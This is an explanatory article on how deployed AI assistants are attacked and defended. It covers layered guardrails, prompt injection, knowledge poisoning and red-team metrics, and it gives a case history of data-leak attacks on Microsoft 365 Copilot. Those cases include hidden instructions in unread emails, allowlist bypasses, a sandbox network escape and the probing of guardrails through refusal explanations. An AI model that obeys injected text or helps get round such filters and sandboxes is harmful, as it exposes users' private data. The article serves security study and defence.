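# Attacks on deployed AI systems: guardrails, filters, model gateways and poisoned grounding data

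## How a deployed AI system is protected

An attack on a deployed AI system is an attempt to make a model that people already use, such as a customer-service chatbot or an office assistant, break its operator's rules or give answers the attacker has chosen. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Operators rarely deploy such a model without guardrails, which are any controls around the model meant to stop forbidden inputs, outputs or actions. Some guardrails are only written instructions, while others are separate programs that can block a request before it reaches the model or cancel an action afterwards.

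These controls matter more as assistants gain access to private files and other software. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers from a company's mail and documents, had repeated data-leak flaws in 2025 and 2026 that affected several layers of protection.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose an employee asks her company's AI assistant how much parental leave she has left and tells it to book the first two weeks of March off. The protective layers described here are typical, though companies may leave some out or put them in a different order.

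Her message first reaches a model gateway, a proxy between the company's applications and its models that routes, logs and filters traffic. Vendors that emphasise filtering call much the same product an AI firewall or model firewall. The gateway can use the sender's identity, the application's name and the volume of recent traffic to turn away an unknown account, block a request to an unapproved model, or cut off an account that sends a thousand messages in an hour. Such rate limits help control costs, and *Input threats*, a guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), also recommends them as a defence against attackers, who usually need many tries to find an input that works. The limits slow these attempts and give defenders time to notice them. However, a rate limit cannot catch a single harmful message from a valid account.

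The employee's message, perhaps with the earlier conversation, then goes to a guard classifier, a separate model that scores text and blocks it if the score is above a set threshold. The classifier can stop requests that resemble known abuse, but it lets the question about leave through. It runs before the system fetches documents, so a company that worries about their contents has to check them separately.

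The application now assembles the model's input. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the deployer's instructions on the task and its limits. For example, the prompt might say that the assistant answers questions about staff policy and never discusses another person's records. The application then adds grounding data, which is outside information given to the model at the time of answering. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model to answer from. In a careful design, the search component receives the employee's access rights along with the question, so it can withhold files that she could not open herself. It ranks passages by relevance, normally without regard to whether they are true or who last edited them.

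The model receives all of this together and drafts an answer. Its training may lead it to refuse a request that no filter anticipated, but refusal is a learned tendency and can vary with the request's wording. An output filter then checks the draft. It can catch a colleague's salary, a password or a link to an unfamiliar website, however it got there, but it can't recognise a wrong leave allowance unless it has the correct figure to compare.

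To book the leave, the model calls a tool, which is a function in other software. The leave system uses ordinary access control to check whether the assistant, acting for this employee, may enter dates in her calendar. The check does not interpret language, so manipulating the model does not change the result. This layer is weak when the assistant has more permissions than it needs. If the company lets the assistant edit everyone's leave, an attacker who controls the assistant can do the same.

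Logs cover the whole path and help people respond to attacks and repair the damage, though they don't stop attacks by themselves. For each request, OWASP recommends recording the identifiers and hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the passages sent to the model. An investigator can then check whether an answer came from a document or the model made it up, and can trace a hidden instruction to the document that contained it and the edit that added it. OWASP advises against logging the full passages because private data could then leak from the log too.

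### Why a system prompt is not an enforced boundary

The system prompt is the easiest of these layers to write and the one deployers are most likely to mistake for an enforced restriction. The model receives the company's instructions, the employee's question and passages from documents as one stream of text. Labels mark the source of each part, but the model has to infer from those labels and the rest of the text which parts have authority.

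In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Developers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the data separately so that the database engine cannot interpret the data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent because they make no internal distinction between data and instructions: "there is only ever 'next token'". Prompt injection, in which someone's text displaces the developer's instructions, may therefore never have as complete a remedy as SQL injection.

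As a partial remedy, developers can put markers around untrusted text, label its origin, or warn the model not to obey it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these useful engineering practices that create no hard security boundary. Developers can also train the model to follow an order of authority, known as the instruction hierarchy. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's version, in which system instructions outrank the application developer's, which outrank the user's, which outrank anything in a tool's output.

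Guo and colleagues define the order as a procedure. Start with the set B₀ of all possible responses. Go through the roles from highest to lowest, and for each role i take the set Cᵢ of responses that its instructions allow. If some responses lie in both sets, keep only those:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ

If no response in Bᵢ₋₁ satisfies the new instruction, the model should ignore that instruction, so Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁. For example, when the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model should ignore the user's request. When the user asks only for a shorter answer, there is no conflict and the model should comply.

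A model learns to approximate this rule from examples, so it doesn't enforce the rule as strictly as ordinary software would. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-5-Mini on conflicting instructions, which another model wrote during training to find conflicts that GPT-5-Mini would handle wrongly. A short program graded every response. Across 16 benchmarks, the fine-tuned model followed the hierarchy in 94.1% of cases on average, up from 84.1% before. Against human testers who adjusted their attacks as they went, the rate rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so nearly 12% of those attacks still succeeded.

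Some researchers have tried to build the separation between instructions and data into the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the numerical representation of data tokens, so that the same word is represented differently in an instruction than in a document. This makes it easier for the model to disregard an injected instruction but, unlike a parameterised query, doesn't guarantee the separation.

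Many models on the market can be made to reveal secrets held in their system prompts. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, November 2026) examined a catalogue of 363 models available through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. The researchers placed a random 16-character code in each model's system prompt, with an order never to reveal it. An AI agent directed by a researcher then tried to obtain the code through conversation, and 296 of the models disclosed it. One disclosure was enough to count, so the result does not measure how often a model would fail. The code was also a meaningless string, which a model might treat differently from a customer's bank details. The other 67 models were not shown to be safe, because 50 tests were still pending at the time of writing and the researchers had discarded 17 models.

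OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* states that a system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control. In one example, a bank's chatbot has a system prompt that sets a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. If the limit exists only in the prompt, a customer can exceed it by getting the model to ignore it. Enforcing the limit in the bank's payment software prevents this, and a customer who reads the whole prompt then gains very little. OWASP therefore recommends putting permissions and authorisation checks in deterministic software, which gives the same result for the same request and leaves a record that people can audit. For the wording of answers, where an exact rule may not exist, it prefers an independent check of the output to another instruction in the prompt.

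### Who attacks, and with what

The most familiar attacker is the user, who types directly into the system and can try again after each refusal. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its rules forbid. In 2023, for example, a customer persuaded a Chevrolet dealership's sales bot to accept one dollar for a new Tahoe as a legally binding offer, a case that Serpa and colleagues list among public incidents. The vendor withdrew the bot. (Usage varies: Serpa and colleagues keep "jailbreak" for harmful content and would call the dealership case a direct prompt injection.)

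A third party can attack the system without an account by writing something that it will later read on another person's behalf, such as an email, a web page or a shared file. If that text contains instructions, the attack is an indirect prompt injection. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The recruiter may never find out. Anthropic notes in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Fable 5.1 that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every vulnerable agent that summarises it. In the company assistant, the input classifier may check the employee's message perfectly and still miss the attack, because it comes in afterwards with the documents.

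Models seem to resist indirect attacks less well than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported low failure rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 when the attack came through the chat, and higher ones when it came through tools and outside content. David C relays a simple design rule for such cases, from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An assistant that reads mail from strangers should therefore have no powers that its operator would not give to strangers. This makes the assistant less convenient, since many people want one specifically to read their mail and act on it.

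A planted falsehood is easy to overlook because it contains no instruction. For example, someone with access to the company's internal wiki changes the leave allowance, or the bank account to which staff should send a supplier's payments. The assistant finds the page, reads it correctly and repeats the false information. Deliberately planting or altering grounding data in this way is called knowledge poisoning. In the formal account of injection that Serpa and colleagues adapt from earlier work, an attack succeeds when the model completes the attacker's task instead of the original one. In knowledge poisoning, the model still completes the original task, but uses false information. A classifier that searches documents for commands therefore won't detect the attack, and even a perfect separation of instructions from data wouldn't prevent the false answer. Defenders instead have to control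 who may write to the collection, compare independent sources, and use retrieval logs to trace the answer to a particular edit.

The last attacker supplies the software, or has broken into the systems of someone who does. Every layer in the request path is a program, and most companies get these programs, the libraries they depend on and the model from outside. A malicious update to a gateway would have the gateway's access to the traffic and to the passwords or keys used to reach model providers, so it would not need to trick the model or evade the classifier. Prompt filters do not help against this attack. The defenses are ordinary software security measures, such as verifying where a package came from and limiting what it can reach once installed.

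### What testers test, and how they count

Because a deployed system can fail in many places, a test needs a stated target. Red teaming is attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides the work into four areas. Model evaluation tests the model alone, including its biases and the refusals it learned in training. Implementation testing covers the controls around the model. Testers try to get past guardrails such as the system prompt, poison the data used for grounding, and defeat model firewalls or proxies. System evaluation, which OWASP also calls infrastructure assessment, covers the other components, their connections and the supply chain. Runtime analysis examines what happens in use, for example when staff trust an answer too readily or one AI component passes a bad result to another. OWASP has since published a longer manual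 with eight phases, but the four areas are still useful for describing where a failure lies. Most of the company assistant's protections belong to implementation, so a good score for the model alone is little evidence that they work.

Results are usually reported as rates. A filter's true positive rate is the share of attacks that it blocks, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly blocks. Lowering the threshold for blocking raises both rates. Because attacks are rare in most companies' traffic, even a small false positive rate can mean that most blocked requests are harmless. In a hypothetical system that receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, a filter with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% blocks 90 attacks and 999 harmless requests. About eleven of every twelve blocked requests are therefore harmless, and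 an operator who receives complaints about them will be tempted to raise the threshold again.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. These two rates can differ widely, as Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 in a test of coding agents show. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against Fable 5.1. The attacker succeeded in 9.26% of all attempts, but it succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent 9.26% chance of success, 200 attempts would have broken almost every scenario, so the successes must have been concentrated in the weaker ones.

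Attacks from a fixed list succeed much less often. On a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its public competitions, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 in coding tasks was 0.3% within 15 attempts. The two tests differ in their scenarios and number of attempts, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to any single factor. Still, it supports Anthropic's warning that static benchmarks can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist known attacks and fall to new ones. An adaptive test, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it, better reflects what a determined adversary would do. The other coding test was partly adaptive, because its attacker had trained on the same scenarios used in the test. Anthropic calls that set-up deliberately permissive, since real attackers seldom know the target so well and risk detection with each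 attempt.

A model's measured attack success rate also depends on how it was tested. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports an attempt-level rate of 0.56% in the coding test, with 13 of 40 scenarios broken. The later Fable 5.1 card reports 2.68% and 27 of 40 for Opus 5. Anyone comparing models across two documents or two vendors should expect differences of this size from the testing alone.

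### How layers combine

Operators stack layers in the hope that one will catch what another misses. The share of attacks that gets past two layers is the share the first misses multiplied by the share of those that the second also misses. Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks when tested alone. If their failures are independent, the second misses 10% of the attacks that get past the first, so 1% of all attacks get past both. If the second misses half of the attacks that get past the first, the total is 5%. If both layers fail on the same attacks, the second catches nothing that the first missed, and the total stays at 10%.

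Adding filters can also increase the number of legitimate requests blocked by mistake. If two filters each wrongly block 1% of legitimate requests, together they block between 1% and 2%, and the total is closest to 2% when their mistakes overlap least. A second filter that adds protection is therefore also likely to add complaints.

Making classifiers fail independently is hard. Two classifiers trained on similar examples tend to miss similar attacks, and buying them from different vendors does not guarantee otherwise. An attacker who can test inputs against both will also keep looking for one that passes both, which puts the defender at much greater risk than a random sample of attacks would.

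A filter with sound judgement can also fail if it and the component behind it read the same input differently. This gap is called a parser differential. In David C's job application, for example, the model receives a hidden sentence that the recruiter cannot see on the displayed page. A filter that examined only the displayed page would miss the sentence too, and more training would not help, because the text never reaches the filter. The fix is for both components to work from the same version of the input.

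Having layers examine different things can reduce overlap. Anthropic runs probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and in a setting called auto mode it adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. Anthropic describes these as failing independently, since the probes act on incoming data and the classifier acts on outgoing actions. That is a sensible reason to expect less overlap, but it does not prove that their failures are statistically independent.

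The probes help less against an attacker who can keep trying. In the Fable 5.1 coding test, they cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 9.26% to 2.05%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell less sharply, from 31 to 18 of 40. For Claude Mythos 5, in the July card, the probes barely changed the success rate per attempt, which went from 0.45% to 0.41%. The counts are small, about 36 successes against 33 in 8,000 attempts, but they are what one would expect if the few attacks that could beat the model could also beat the probes.

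Auto mode did far better in the July card's browser test. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and broke 81 of 129 scenarios. With auto mode on, one attempt succeeded. Against Mythos 5, the rate fell from 29.7% to zero. These are impressive results for layers of protection around a model that is weak on its own. They may somewhat overstate the protection, because the attacks in the later card's version of the test were developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and reused on newer models. That result therefore does not show how well auto mode would resist an attack designed with it in mind.

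## Microsoft 365 Copilot: repeated data leaks through several layers, 2025 to 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for organisations, and Copilot Personal is its consumer counterpart, which users can connect to their own mail and storage. Between June 2025 and December 2026, two teams of security researchers published five named attacks on these assistants: EchoLeak, Reprompt, SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak. Each attack let an outsider make the assistant send a user's private data to a server the outsider controlled. Microsoft has fixed all the flaws, and no victims are publicly known.

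### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). They published it on 11 June, after Microsoft had fixed it. The attacker only had to send the victim an email with hidden instructions. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything. When she asked Copilot a question to which the email seemed relevant, Copilot retrieved it as grounding data together with her private material, and the model followed the instructions. Aim called this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that a model can be manipulated into disclosing information outside its intended context.

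*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the attack, shows that it succeeded only because several controls failed together. An injection classifier should have recognised the instructions in the email and kept them from the model. A link filter should have removed outside addresses from the answer. A network allowlist, which names the only addresses a web page may contact, should have stopped the victim's browser from sending data to the attacker's server. Any one of these controls would have prevented the theft if it had worked, and the link filter or the allowlist would have done so even if the model had obeyed the attacker completely.

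The three controls failed for different reasons. The classifier did not flag the email as an attack. The link filter missed a form of link that the browser would act on (a parser differential). The allowlist worked as written, but it included a Microsoft service that could forward requests to other addresses. These failures were not independent chance events, because anyone with a Copilot subscription can send test emails to their own account and work out how to bypass one layer at a time.

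Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had already updated its products and that the flaw had not affected customers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also recorded no exploitation, but judged that attackers could automate the attack, in an assessment reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit in the sense that it worked on a live commercial product.

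### Two severity scores for one flaw

EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it at 7.5 (high). Both used version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, so the difference comes entirely from the values each entered.

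Microsoft and the NVD agreed that the attack works over a network, is not complex, and requires neither an account nor any action by the victim, which together give an exploitability score of 3.9. They also agreed that the loss of confidentiality is high. Only Microsoft added a low loss of integrity, meaning that an attacker could alter some data, and a "changed scope", meaning that a flaw in one component harms something under another component's control.

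The system first combines the losses of confidentiality (c), integrity (i) and availability (a) into one number:

L = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − i)(1 − a)

A high loss counts as 0.56, a low one as 0.22 and none as 0. For the NVD, L is 0.56. With unchanged scope, the impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.6, and adding the exploitability gives 7.5. For Microsoft, L is 1 − (0.44 × 0.78), or about 0.66. Microsoft rates the scope as changed, so a different formula applies and gives an impact of 4.7. Adding the exploitability, multiplying by 1.08 and rounding up gives 9.3. Changing the scope alone would have raised the NVD's score to 8.6, and the low integrity loss accounts for the remaining 0.7.

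The public record gives no reasons for either choice. Scope is hard to settle for an assistant like this, because one can reasonably treat Copilot and the mailbox it reads as one service or two.

### Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch

Varonis, which sells data-security products, found the next three attacks. Each required one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contained a question, which Copilot ran as though the user had typed it.

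The Reprompt attack affected Copilot Personal. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that Varonis used it to take the target's name, location and details of events from the chat history. The attack continued after the user closed the chat, and security software on company computers did not detect it. Copilot's built-in safety controls also failed. According to BeyondMachines, the attack needed no connected apps. Varonis reported the flaw on 31 August 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 13 January 2026. The only known thefts were the researchers' own demonstrations.

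With SearchLeak, Varonis applied the same idea to the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is supposed to have stronger guardrails. The attack could reach email, calendar entries and indexed files. One-time login codes were especially exposed because they often sit in an inbox while still valid. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes two controls that failed after Copilot had accepted the planted question. An output filter made active content harmless only once the answer was complete, but the browser displayed and acted on the answer as it arrived. The network allowlist included another Microsoft service that could contact outside addresses. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) points out that filters that check a link's domain were also little help, because the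 domain was Microsoft's own.

Microsoft published its official entry for SearchLeak, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on 4 June 2026 as CVE-2026-42824. The entry lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited, but does not explain the fix.

Varonis found CoSnitch, another flaw in Copilot Personal, by asking the assistant about its own protections. The assistant often explained why it had refused a request, and the researchers learned more about its guardrails from each explanation. The resulting attack could reach a user's connected mail, storage and calendar, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. It could also plant instructions in the assistant's saved memory. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025 and found no evidence of abuse. UNU, the United Nations University, dates both the repair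 and the public notice to 18 August 2026. Microsoft has not disclosed what it changed.

Microsoft told the news site Dark Reading that CoSnitch did not affect enterprise customers, according to Waxell's *CoSnitch Copilot Flaw* (2026). That is true of the product, but Waxell also reports the researcher's caveat that people often forward work mail to personal accounts or keep work files there.

The scores for these flaws are even harder to compare than the two for EchoLeak, because they reflect Microsoft's scoring choices as much as the attacks. Microsoft scored SearchLeak at 6.5, using the NVD's inputs for EchoLeak except that SearchLeak required a click. With the changed scope and low integrity loss that Microsoft had chosen for EchoLeak, SearchLeak would have scored 8.2. CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) also required a click, but Microsoft scored it at 8.8 by entering high losses of integrity and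 availability as well as confidentiality. A planted memory might justify the high integrity loss, but the high availability loss is puzzling because the same record classes the flaw as information disclosure.

The one-click attacks also need a different fix from EchoLeak. EchoLeak's instructions came from an outsider's email, so a model that perfectly followed the instruction hierarchy would have ignored them. In a one-click attack, the application submits the question in the link as the user's own, so the same model could obey it without breaking any rule. The flaw is in the application, which treats a click as consent to whatever the link contains. Ordinary software can fix this, for example by displaying the question and waiting for the user to submit it.

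### ReLeak

The Aim Security team that discovered EchoLeak joined Cato Networks when Cato bought Aim in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, under the name Cato AI Labs, the team published ReLeak, a set of three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Like EchoLeak, all three start with an email that the victim never opens but that Copilot retrieves when the victim asks an ordinary work question. Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Microsoft's protections against injected instructions blocked none of them.

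The attacks differ in how the data gets out. In one, a trusted Microsoft service fetched an external image, and the request for the image carried the data. This attack resembles the allowlist weakness in SearchLeak, and Cato reported it within about three months of Microsoft's notice that SearchLeak was fully mitigated. In another, Copilot saved a document containing a link, which Microsoft's background processing later followed. The browser's allowlist did not apply to that request because the user's browser did not make it.

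The third attack used Copilot's ability to write and run code. That code runs in a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to have no network access, but the researchers got around the restriction and sent data straight to an outside server. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a score of 8.6. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that the network block was a documented feature of the sandbox, so customers had reason to rely on it. This failure is more worrying than a missed email because a network block is meant to hold no matter what the model has read.

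Microsoft fixed the sandbox flaw on 17 September, the saved-file flaw on 11 November and the image flaw on 15 November, all on its own servers. Cato knows of no attacks that used these flaws against real customers. The hackers in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) were Cato's researchers, though its headline about a "campaign" that seeks to steal data from victims could suggest otherwise.

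### Microsoft's account of its defences

Microsoft says it protects Copilot and its agents with "a system of integrated controls and capabilities", which includes measures against "AI hijacking". A 2025 blog post from its Security Response Center, *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, groups the defences by whether they prevent an injection, detect it or limit its effects. To prevent injections, Microsoft hardens its system prompts and marks outside text as untrusted, a technique it calls spotlighting. It detects them with a classifier called Prompt Shields. To limit their effects, it relies on access rights and sensitivity labels, blocks known ways of sending data out, and asks for the user's consent before some actions.

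Microsoft acknowledges in its post that the first two kinds of defence are probabilistic and that some injections will succeed. It therefore depends on the last group to keep a successful injection from doing harm. The public cases are most damaging to these defences, because EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak each used a route for getting data out that Microsoft had left open or had not fully closed.

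Access rights limited the damage in attacks such as SearchLeak, where the attacker could reach only what the signed-in user could open. But an employee may have access to thousands of files, and an assistant that reads a stranger's email with all of that employee's privileges breaks the design rule that David C relays. Varonis advises customers to let Copilot index less content, which would leave less for any future attacker to take.

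Sensitivity labels have also failed without an attacker. In January 2026 a fault allowed Copilot Chat to use emails marked confidential from a user's own drafts and sent items, despite rules meant to exclude them. Microsoft told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see, and that it had corrected the configuration worldwide. The harm was small, but customers who relied on the labels to keep such mail away from the model, and so out of an attacker's reach, lacked that protection while the fault lasted.

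### Has there been too little progress?

Cato's researchers concluded from ReLeak that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Microsoft can reply that it fixed every reported flaw before any known attack, without customers having to install anything. The time each fix took varied widely.

| Attack | Reported | Repaired | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | By 11 June 2025 | Up to about 5 months |
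| Reprompt | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 | 4½ months |
| SearchLeak | No date in Microsoft's record | By 4 June 2026 | Unknown |
| CoSnitch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | About 8 months |
| ReLeak: sandbox | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 4 to 7 weeks |
| ReLeak: saved files | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 12 to 15 weeks |
| ReLeak: images | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 12 to 16 weeks |

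Security researchers commonly give a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Microsoft easily met that deadline for the sandbox flaw, came close to it for the other two ReLeak flaws, and missed it by a wide margin for Reprompt and CoSnitch. The 2026 repairs to the work product look faster than the repair of EchoLeak, but there are too few cases to establish a trend.

No victims are known, which is reassuring but doesn't show that there were none. CISA assessed EchoLeak three days after publication, and its assessment concerns evidence of exploitation, which these attacks rarely leave. The victim sees little or nothing, and the stolen data may leave through a service that the company's monitoring trusts. Microsoft has the best view of its own servers, but "not exploited" in its records presumably means only that it found no exploitation there. An attacker would also have had to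 discover the flaw independently before it was fixed, which is possible. Microsoft credits Lior Adar of Varonis, Spandan Pokhrel and its own employee Anshuman Goel for CoSnitch. If they worked separately, others could also have found it during the eight months before the fix.

Cato has the better case on the narrower question of injected email. Eighteen months after EchoLeak, a stranger's email could still take control of the assistant, and the defences built to recognise such emails missed all three attacks. ReLeak cannot show whether finding these attacks had become harder. If the team needed two days in 2025 and two months in 2026, that would be real progress, but the published result would look much the same. Neither company has released such figures. Cato and Varonis also sell security products and benefit when customers worry about Copilot, so their general verdicts should be treated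 with care. This casts little doubt on the flaws themselves, which Microsoft acknowledged and fixed.

### A flaw of design, or a heavily studied product?

Five named attacks in eighteen months might mean that Copilot has a faulty design, or that many skilled people are examining a product with access to valuable data. The Next Web concluded that the design was at fault, describing the first three cases to affect Copilot as three disclosures in six months that each got past the protections of the previous fix. But EchoLeak and SearchLeak became public a year apart, and Reprompt, which came between them, affected a different product.

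Without comparable records for rival assistants, the number of cases can't show whether Copilot is worse than they are. All five named attacks come from two teams that returned to a target they already knew. Microsoft also publishes CVE entries for flaws it has already repaired on its own servers, which it says it does for transparency, so a vendor that repaired similar flaws silently would appear to have a cleaner record. The five attacks also leave out flaws that never became widely known by name. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records another Copilot disclosure flaw with a score of 9.3, and GCVE (2026) lists one in Microsoft 365 Copilot from May 2026.

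Aim's researchers attributed EchoLeak to design flaws typical of assistants that use RAG, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the developer Simon Willison calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products". He says the danger comes from combining access to private data, exposure to an outsider's text and some way of sending data out. An assistant that reads a company's mail already has the first two, and each new feature, such as displaying images, saving files or running code, may add the third.

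After Microsoft repaired EchoLeak, the same team used the same way in and found three other ways to get data out. Microsoft's repairs closed individual exits, but the model still received a stranger's text and the user's private files as one stream. This supports the view that EchoLeak and ReLeak stem from a design flaw and not only from particular bugs, though a whole class of assistants shares the flaw and Microsoft did not invent it. The public knows of so many cases in Copilot in particular because researchers have studied it heavily.

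The charge is weaker for the three attacks that began with a link. They depended on a design decision to run a question without asking the user, which Microsoft could reverse without solving prompt injection. The late output filter and the leaky sandbox are also conventional software faults with standard fixes. A lasting fix for injected email would have to restrict what the assistant can do with private data after it reads an outsider's text, as the research design CaMeL attempts to do. Until Microsoft adopts something similar, it will have to find and close every route by which data can leak before an attacker finds it, including routes opened by new features.

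## Public guard classifiers under independent test

Microsoft's defences against injected instructions missed the emails in EchoLeak and in all three ReLeak attacks, but outsiders cannot download those defences to measure how often they fail. Meta, Google, IBM, Alibaba and others publish guard classifiers that outsiders can test this way. Several of these classifiers score above 90% on public test sets but do far worse on text unlike their training data.

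### Examples, a score and a threshold

A guard classifier learns from examples labelled as attacks or as harmless. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, document the process in full. They assembled 35,000 prompts, about half of them attacks, and used 27,093 for training. During training, software adjusts the classifier's internal values until attacks tend to score near 1 and harmless prompts near 0. The operator then needs a rule for acting on the score, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, write in this form:

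block the prompt P if s(P) > τ

Here s(P) is the score and τ the threshold, which sets the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms.

Shire and Kim chose the threshold τ using a second set of 3,989 prompts and kept a third set of 3,918 for the final test. They tried thresholds in steps of 0.002 and took the one with the highest F1, a common measure that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of blocked prompts that were attacks, and recall is the true positive rate.

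F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best threshold can vary widely between training runs of the same classifier. When Shire and Kim trained one classifier five times from different random starting points, the chosen thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, though F1 hardly changed. An operator therefore can't copy a threshold from one version of a classifier to the next.

Some guards are general language models that receive a prompt and write a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". A written verdict has no threshold to adjust, so the wording of the guard's instructions sets the balance between missed attacks and false alarms. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, gave the same model four differently worded instructions, and its detection of indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%. The wording that caught 93% also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.4% for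 the wording that caught 11%. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by asking a model for a grade from 0 to 9 and using the weight it gives each digit to produce a score, which allows an adjustable threshold.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

A filter with a false positive rate of 1% already blocks mostly harmless requests when one request in a thousand is an attack, and the imbalance grows as attacks become rarer. Suppose a system receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks, and its filter has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. The filter stops 95 attacks. It also blocks 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, which is 9,999. Of its 10,094 alarms, only 0.94% are real. For any share of attacks π, true positive rate T and false positive rate F,

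precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Catching more attacks would barely improve precision. A filter that caught all 100 would still have a precision of only 0.99%. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

To be 95% confident of such a low rate, a tester would need to run roughly 32,000 harmless requests without one false alarm. Researchers often work with far fewer. *PVDetector* (2026) describes a detector whose developers set the threshold so that it flagged at most one of 100 harmless queries (1%). If a developer picks the lowest threshold that meets this condition, there is about a one-in-five chance that the actual false positive rate is above 3%.

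Shire and Kim calculated how the precision of their own best classifier changes as attacks become rarer. It was 89% when one request in ten was an attack and 7% when one in a thousand was. Test sets are usually close to half attacks, so a high F1 score on them is a poor guide to how many alarms will be false in use.

### Harmful content and injected instructions

Guard classifiers do at least two different jobs, and vendors' names for them do not always make clear which. Harmful-content guards are meant to detect requests such as how to build a weapon, even when nothing in the request tries to override the model's instructions. Injection detectors are meant to detect text that does try to override those instructions, such as an injected order to forward an email, which contains nothing harmful in itself.

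Fomin, of the security company Zenity, tested both kinds of guard on the same collection of prompts. Meta's Llama Guard, a harmful-content guard, caught 97.4% of harmful requests but only 27.4% of indirect injections. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which looks for injections and jailbreaks, caught 36.7% of the harmful requests and 37.3% of the indirect injections, with far fewer false alarms. An injection detector from the company ProtectAI caught none of the harmful requests, which it was not built to detect, so a company that bought it to stop them would have no protection.

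### Young's ten guard models

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guard models, mainly harmful-content guards, on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of these, 1,300 came from published collections, including JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful and harmless requests. Young wrote the other 145 for the study. Young ran each prompt once through each model and used a program to classify the reply as "refuse" or "allow".

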